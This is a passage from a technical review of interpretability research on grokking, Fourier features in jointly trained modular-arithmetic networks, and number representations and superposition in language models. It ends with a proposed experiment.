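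### Why the solution looks fragile

Although the path has few directions, Xu found that the change in each weight matrix is hard to compress. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can act on, which is at most 128 in the smaller networks. In the first paper, reducing the change in every matrix to rank 64 cut accuracy to about 1%. Xu saw the same effect after keeping only the largest half of the individual changes, which made up 99.3% of the total squared size, and after making the total change 5% smaller or larger. Xu calls the solution "holographic", meaning that information is spread across all the weights.

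This fragility may come largely from Xu's test setup, because all the tests compress Δθ, the difference between the final and initial weights (own derivation). With Xu's settings and a weight decay of 1, the optimiser shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step. The random initial weights therefore halve about every 700 steps, and only about two millionths of them remain by step 13,000. Δθ thus contains nearly all of the initial weights with their signs reversed, so any compression that loses part of Δθ leaves random weights in the rebuilt network.

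The 5% test shows this most clearly:

θ₀ + 0.95 Δθ = 0.95 θ_final + 0.05 θ₀

The rebuilt network is a slightly shrunk copy of the trained one plus 5% of its random initial weights. Adding the initial weights can do far more damage than shrinking alone, because they may be much larger than the trained weights. By contrast, multiplying a head's output weights by 0.95 would not change any answers, because it would shrink every score by the same factor.

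The measurements in Xu's second paper fit this explanation. Across the shared layers, about half of the available directions accounted for 90% of the squared size of the changes, and 77% to 80% of the directions accounted for 99%. Random matrices of the same shapes would need about 56% and 82% of the directions (own derivation), so the changes are only slightly more concentrated than noise. The shape of this distribution barely varied with weight decay, as expected if the random start dominates it.

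With changes to the shared layers cut to rank 64, the smallest network kept 67% accuracy at a weight decay of 0.1 but only 3.5% at 1. Xu infers that stronger decay pushes essential information into the weaker directions. Another possible explanation is that stronger decay makes the learned weights smaller, so the same amount of leftover noise does more harm. Cutting only the heads to rank 64 left accuracy above 99%.

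Compressing the final weights would avoid the problem. If a network trained on addition and multiplication uses about five additive and four multiplicative frequencies, its embedding needs 18 dimensions for them, plus perhaps one or two to distinguish zero. Reducing the embedding from 128 dimensions to about 20 should then leave the network's accuracy largely intact. If accuracy fell sharply, the claim that joint solutions are spread over the full rank of the weights would be much stronger.

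Xu also deleted part of each gradient outside the main directions of the path during training. Deleting 1% delayed grokking by 27% to 29%, and deleting between 10% and 25% prevented it within the step limit. Each result comes from one seed. The shorter delays are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because repeating a run shifted grokking on addition by 4,900 steps. In the three-task network, deleting 2% also caused a longer delay than deleting 5%. The complete failures are more convincing, but the two-task network did grok when Xu deleted 50%. Xu suggests that such a large change opens another route to the solution.

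### Are there shared frequencies in these weights?

Neither paper reports a Fourier spectrum, so their results can't show whether the tasks share frequencies. The second paper lists the connection between the path's main directions and Fourier waves as an open problem.

Xu's follow-up, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looks for waves in the recent changes to the weights. It takes 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights and finds their leading directions. It then shifts the weights slightly along one of these directions and records, for every pair (a, b), the squared size of the change in the body's output. Averaging these values over groups of pairs gives a curve whose frequencies can be measured.

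In a network trained on addition alone, the response was strongest at frequencies 25 and 26. In a network trained only on a² + b², frequency 26 held 9% of the power and the peak was elsewhere. When a network learned a² + b² together with addition and multiplication, frequency 26 held 20% of the power and was the peak. Xu concludes that the network reuses part of its addition mechanism for the quadratic task. The comparison apparently uses one seed.

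Other explanations are possible (own derivation). Both the update directions and the response belong to the shared body, which has to add as well as compute a² + b². If Xu grouped the pairs by a + b, an additive wave would appear whether or not the quadratic task used it. A match would be stronger evidence if the pairs were grouped by a² + b², but the grouping is unclear from the description of this comparison. Squaring a wave at frequency 13 also produces a wave at 26, so a peak at 26 doesn't establish that the network itself uses frequency 26. Deleting a frequency from the joint network and testing it on a² + b² would show more directly whether the quadratic task uses that frequency.

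Yudin reports a more specific case of sharing, in which addition and parity both use frequency 74 modulo 149. A wave at this frequency covers almost half a turn per step, so it nearly alternates between even and odd numbers. Yudin suggests that addition grokked last because it could not use the shared direction until the network had learned parity.

The algebra supports a partial overlap (own derivation). On the numbers from 0 to 148, about 81% of the even-odd pattern's energy is at frequency 74, and the rest is spread over other frequencies. The pattern can't be a single wave because 148 and 0 are both even and are adjacent on the circle. Parity therefore closely matches frequency 74, but Yudin's claim that it needs exactly one wave is too strong.

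The proposed cause of the delay is less certain. Yudin says that the grokking times of parity and addition moved together in every seed, but this could happen if some runs were faster overall. Yudin also steered all four tasks to chosen answers with 97% to 100% accuracy by changing the network's final activations. This confirms how the output layer reads the answers, but it doesn't test whether addition needs the direction used by parity. To test that, one could train the same network without parity and see whether addition groks earlier.

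### Learning one task after another

In joint training, a network trains on both tasks from the start. If it learns addition first instead, weight decay has already removed most of what addition doesn't need when training on multiplication begins. This may be why Castellon and Biswas's networks typically stalled near 43% on multiplication, whereas all of Xu's joint networks with weight decay learned both tasks.

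Their control experiments suggest that the embedding is an important part of the problem. Freezing it after the first task made networks of every type they tested less likely to escape the plateau, which agrees with the frozen-embedding results of Furuta and colleagues. The network apparently needs to rebuild its embedding for the second task, and it often fails even when it is free to do so.

The arrangement of the connections also mattered. Among the sparse networks, 11 of 15 with regularly patterned connections escaped the plateau, compared with 4 of 15 with the same number of connections placed at random. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Two-thirds of the randomly connected networks ended between 50% and 95%, while the regular ones more often either succeeded or clearly failed. Castellon and Biswas suspect that regular patterns help because every neuron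 keeps some of its connections, but they have not confirmed this.

The plateau may reflect memorisation rather than partial knowledge of multiplication (own derivation). As with a² + ab + b², a network that memorises its training pairs and ignores the order of the inputs would score close to the share of pairs used for training. If the training set contained about 43% of the products, this would be enough to produce the plateau. Varying the size of the training set would test this explanation, because the plateau should move with it.

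The gap between joint and sequential training is also hard to measure across studies that use different networks. A direct comparison would require training one architecture on both tasks together, on addition first, and on multiplication first. The sequential runs would keep examples of the first task in the training data after the second is introduced. If multiplication still stalled after addition, forgetting could not explain it, and the likely obstacle would be the additive solution already in the weights.

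## Does joint training make small networks resemble models trained on natural data?

A network trained on a single modular task can use all its dimensions and neurons for that task, which may be why its waves are so clean. A language model has to fit numbers, grammar and facts into the same layers. If competition for dimensions and neurons makes representations less clean, training a small network on more tasks should make its representations more like a language model's.

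Researchers can test this resemblance by measuring four properties: how few frequencies dominate the number spectrum, how many features each dimension carries, how many tasks reuse the same component, and how much an edit aimed at one task damages the others. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as the value of one wave.

### The waves that language models use for numbers

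Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of unseen questions right. Its number embeddings had strong components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and so did the contributions of its later layers to the answer. (The period is the number of steps after which a wave repeats.) The model also used waves with much longer periods, which indicate the approximate size of the answer. Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short periods and measured accuracy:

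| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods longer than about 10 | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Shorter periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the low-frequency Fourier components from the MLP layers tended to make the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, though the last digit was still right. Removing the high-frequency components from the attention layers made its answers wrong by less than 6.

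Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described number representations as a helix, which combines a straight line for the size of the number with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They fitted helices in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. To test the fit, they ran a model on one problem, replaced its representation of a number with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the matching answer rose. The table shows the largest effect at any layer of the model GPT-J, as a percentage of the effect of inserting the full representation:

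| Task | Helix | Nine strongest principal components |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 102% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix works well for addition and subtraction but is incomplete for three of the other tasks. For a × 1.5, it may lack a period of 20 (own derivation). The last digit of the answer depends on a modulo 20, but the helix's short periods determine a only modulo 10. For example, 4 and 14 are equal modulo 10, but multiplying them by 1.5 gives 6 and 21.

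Štefánik and colleagues found that how closely a model's output representation matches sine waves predicts its accuracy at arithmetic, according to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors.

### Base 10 sets the periods

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tested, including non-transformers, and in older word embeddings. Even a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in training text has these peaks, presumably because people favour round numbers.

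Natural data therefore doesn't simply produce a dense spectrum. Of the 500 possible frequencies for 1,000 number tokens, only five repeat every ten steps (own derivation). A joint network with many equally strong frequencies would be less like a language model in this respect.

The same periods can appear without any natural text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters from scratch on addition alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, read in blocks of three, the transformers learned periods of 2, 5 and 10 with either of two optimisers. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, plus a possible carry. When Fu and colleagues instead wrote six-digit numbers in base 15, the embedding encoded remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, whose only prime factor is 2, the Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies.

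When each number and answer was a single token, the frequencies varied with the optimiser and the random seed. Fu and colleagues explain that this task doesn't force the network to work with remainders. This fits an earlier result of Zhou and colleagues, who trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token addition. The model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its Fourier representation had no strong short-period components. The smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% from scratch, but 100% with all five seeds when it started with frozen embeddings from a pre-trained model.

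Adding blocks of digits resembles joint training, since one network has to solve several linked modular problems. But the network resembles language models because of how the numbers are written, so training on more tasks modulo 97 probably would not produce the same resemblance. A composite modulus alone doesn't seem to be enough either, because McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a single composite modulus and found no preference for its factors.

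### A peak does not guarantee usable information

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding, scoring it from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The classifier scored 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 modulo 10 on embeddings from a transformer trained on ordinary text. It scored at chance on embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM's Fourier peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

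An example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding places each number on a line at its last digit plus B times its number of tens. If B is tiny, all numbers ending in 7 lie close to 7, so a classifier can easily pick them out. If B is 10, the result is the ordinary number line, where numbers ending in 7 are spread among the others. The period-10 waves are equally strong in both cases because their strength depends only on the average position for each last digit.

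Peaks and readable remainders also depend on different aspects of the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, the peaks remained but the classifier did no better than chance. When they moved whole strings of numbers into unrelated passages, the classifier's score modulo 10 fell from 85 to 29. When each training sequence contained at most one number, the score was 45. The model therefore learns usable remainders partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

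Word statistics can produce circles for other concepts too. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that when the co-occurrence of a set of words, such as the months, depends only on how far apart they are in a repeating order, the main directions of their embeddings are Fourier waves. A language model can therefore learn waves from word statistics alone, whereas a modular network learns them because they solve its task. Similar spectra are thus weak evidence of a similar mechanism, and measures such as FFD and IPR cannot establish one by themselves.

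### A shared adding mechanism in a language model

Questions such as "what month is six months after August?" are modular addition in words. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B first computes the ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than answering with waves of period 12. When they transferred the internal result of a months question into an addition prompt, the model gave the ordinary sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100 as correct.

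A small network could also handle several moduli this way, but the language model's second step is unreliable. The model answered 82% of months questions correctly when the offset was at most 12, and most of its errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the year.

Feucht and colleagues traced the adding step to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one MLP layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. By the same criterion, 16 neurons mattered for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and different groups write to orthogonal directions.

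### When do features share dimensions?

The second property, several features per dimension, is often taken as a sign of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard toy model of superposition in 2022. In the version described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), a network compresses 100 features x into 20 hidden values h and then tries to reconstruct them:

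h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In 20 dimensions, 100 directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so an active feature also affects the reconstruction of others. If most features are zero most of the time, these errors rarely add up, and the network can store more features.

Superposition in this model has two main conditions. First, the features must outnumber the dimensions. Otherwise, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, all the represented features can have directions at right angles to each other. Second, only a few features should be active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that features tend to get cleaner directions if they are often active, are important, or need to be accurate.

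With two or three modular tasks, the embedding does not meet the first condition (own derivation). At p = 97, any feature of a residue is a list of 97 values, so at most 97 features can be independent. However many operations the network learns, a 128-dimensional embedding can keep all of these separate, and the next layer can compute any other feature from them. The entangled spectra that Dalal and colleagues found for addition and multiplication therefore don't require superposition in an embedding of this size.

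Competition for neurons could begin sooner, because addition alone used most of the neurons in the network of Nanda and colleagues. A second task would have to take over some of these neurons or share them. But the network might need far fewer neurons per frequency than it used, so there could still be room for a second task.

The second condition also fails in the embedding, since a cosine wave modulo an odd prime is never exactly zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rarity is not a universal criterion. In one of the models it describes, sharing is favoured when a feature has a high fourth moment, which is the average of its fourth power after scaling to a variance of 1. A feature that is non-zero in 5% of inputs, always with the same magnitude, has a fourth moment of 20, while a cosine wave's is only 1.5 (own derivation). Modular waves are therefore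 poor candidates for superposition by this measure too.

An operator token can make features in later layers active on fewer inputs, because those layers need only the waves for the current operation. With three equally common operations, each operation's own features can be inactive on two-thirds of inputs. That share rises to 95% with 20 operations and 99% with 100. Separate heads, as in Xu's networks, do not have this effect, because the shared body must compute features for every task on every input.

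### Comparing the four properties

| Property | One modular task | Two or three modular tasks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number spectrum | Usually three to five strong frequencies in a transformer | A few peaks for addition and subtraction; multiplication adds a broad background in the additive basis | Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, plus long waves for size |
| Features per dimension | Most neurons follow one frequency | Addition and multiplication mix in the same embedding dimensions; no test of superposition | Probably many overall, but the known adding neurons each follow one period |
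| Reuse by several tasks | Does not apply | Addition and subtraction probably share frequencies | The same few neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours |
| Damage to other tasks | Does not apply | From under 1 to 98.9 percentage points, depending on the set-up | Adding neurons serve four tasks, so removing them should harm all four |

The neurons that language models use for addition look about as clean as those of a network trained only on modular addition, at least on these four tasks, so language models are not uniformly messier than single-task networks. Networks also don't need to grok to develop clean neurons. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it steadily, and in both, each neuron responded mainly to one frequency.

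Numbers are also a small part of what a language model represents. GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions in each layer, and a helix with four periods needs at most nine of them, one for the line and two for each circle. Any competition for dimensions must come mostly from features other than numbers, and a network trained on a mixture of modular tasks has no comparable set of other features.

The last row combines two kinds of damage. An edit can harm another task because both tasks need the same computation, or because unrelated features overlap. Feucht and colleagues observed the first kind when they switched off just two neurons that distinguish even from odd sums, and the model's answers to months questions shifted towards neighbouring months. The most severe damage in small networks was also of the first kind, because Riemenschneider and Frank removed a subspace that two languages shared. Interference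 between unrelated tasks would be better evidence of superposition, but nobody appears to have measured it in a joint modular network.

### Two ways to read the evidence

One interpretation is that joint training makes small networks somewhat more like models trained on natural data. Dalal and colleagues report that entangled spectra make it harder to edit one operation alone, a familiar difficulty with language models. Both kinds of model also reuse more of their computation across tasks. Networks trained on hundreds of linear tasks develop a procedure that works on new ones, and Llama-3.1-8B adds months with the same neurons it uses to add numbers. On this view, two or three tasks are too few to show the full effect.

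The other reading is that modular mixtures remain a different kind of problem from natural text, however many tasks they include. Each operation has a small, complete dataset, and algebra determines which waves can solve it. The answers must be exact and the features are always active, which favours clean directions. Natural text is open-ended, its features range from common to very rare, and an approximate answer often reduces the error, all of which favour superposition.

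For two or three tasks, the second reading fits the evidence better. Joint networks resemble language models in reusing components, but related tasks would encourage reuse even in a network with unlimited space. Mixed embedding dimensions are ambiguous evidence because the next layer can undo the mixing. The fragile weights Xu reports might suggest interference, but they may instead be explained by leftover random weights. The first reading could still be right for dozens of tasks or a much narrower network.

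### An experiment that could decide between them

A decisive experiment would vary the number of tasks and the width of the network while holding the modulus, depth, number of neurons, weight decay and examples per task fixed. The tasks should be equally difficult but need different waves, which is possible with relabelled addition (own derivation). For each task i, choose a random reordering πᵢ of the residues and define the answer as

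πᵢ⁻¹( πᵢ(a) + πᵢ(b) mod p )

Each such task is exactly as hard on its own as ordinary addition for a network that learns its embedding, but the waves for different tasks are unrelated. A second series could use a + b + cᵢ, with a different constant cᵢ for each task. These tasks can all use the same waves, so this series would show the effects of adding tasks without adding features. In both series, an operator token would identify the task.

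With five frequencies per task, each relabelled addition needs ten dimensions of the embedding. A width of 32 therefore fits three tasks without overlap, and a width of 64 fits six. At p = 97, a width of 128 is enough for any number of tasks.

Networks this narrow may not learn even one task, so each width needs a single-task control. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) found that networks failed to generalise when the embedding width was below roughly the size of the modulus. If this were always true, no network that groks could be narrow enough to force superposition in its number embedding (own derivation). The paper attributes the failure to the network needing all the Fourier waves, but many trained transformers use only about five frequencies. Kam and colleagues narrowed one layer of a network that learned modular addition. At widths of 4 and 8, the network memorised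 but did not generalise. At larger widths it did generalise, with a longer delay the narrower the layer was. This suggests that a width well below the modulus can be enough for generalisation.

Training also has to continue until every task has converged. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where superposition should not occur. In the first set of runs, 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition when each was active only 1% of the time, because these rare features had received too few updates. A network with 100 operations would face the same problem.

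The four measurements could then work as follows:

1. For the spectrum, count the frequencies that each task needs in its own relabelled basis.
2. For features per dimension, find the direction of each wave in the embedding and measure the overlap between different tasks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes an interference matrix, WᵀW, that records such overlaps. Random directions in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so the result should be compared with that level.
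3. For reuse, select the most important neurons for each task separately and count how many appear on several lists, as Feucht and colleagues did.
4. For damage, delete one task's key frequencies from the embedding and measure the loss on every other task.

The fourth measurement needs a control because deleting five frequencies at p = 97 also removes about 10% of an unrelated wave's energy, even if the tasks occupy separate dimensions (own derivation). *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a suitable one. It removes the frequencies that are strongest in the first-layer weights and compares the result with the average result of removing each of 20 random sets of the same size.

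If superposition occurs, overlap and damage to unrelated tasks should increase at a width of 32 once the network learns a fourth relabelled addition, but not at a width of 128 or in the series whose tasks differ only by constants. If narrow networks fail to learn the fourth task, that would support the view that exact modular tasks do not easily share dimensions. If edits to individual dimensions harm every task at all widths, while edits to one task's directions harm only that task, the tasks would be mixed but not in superposition.
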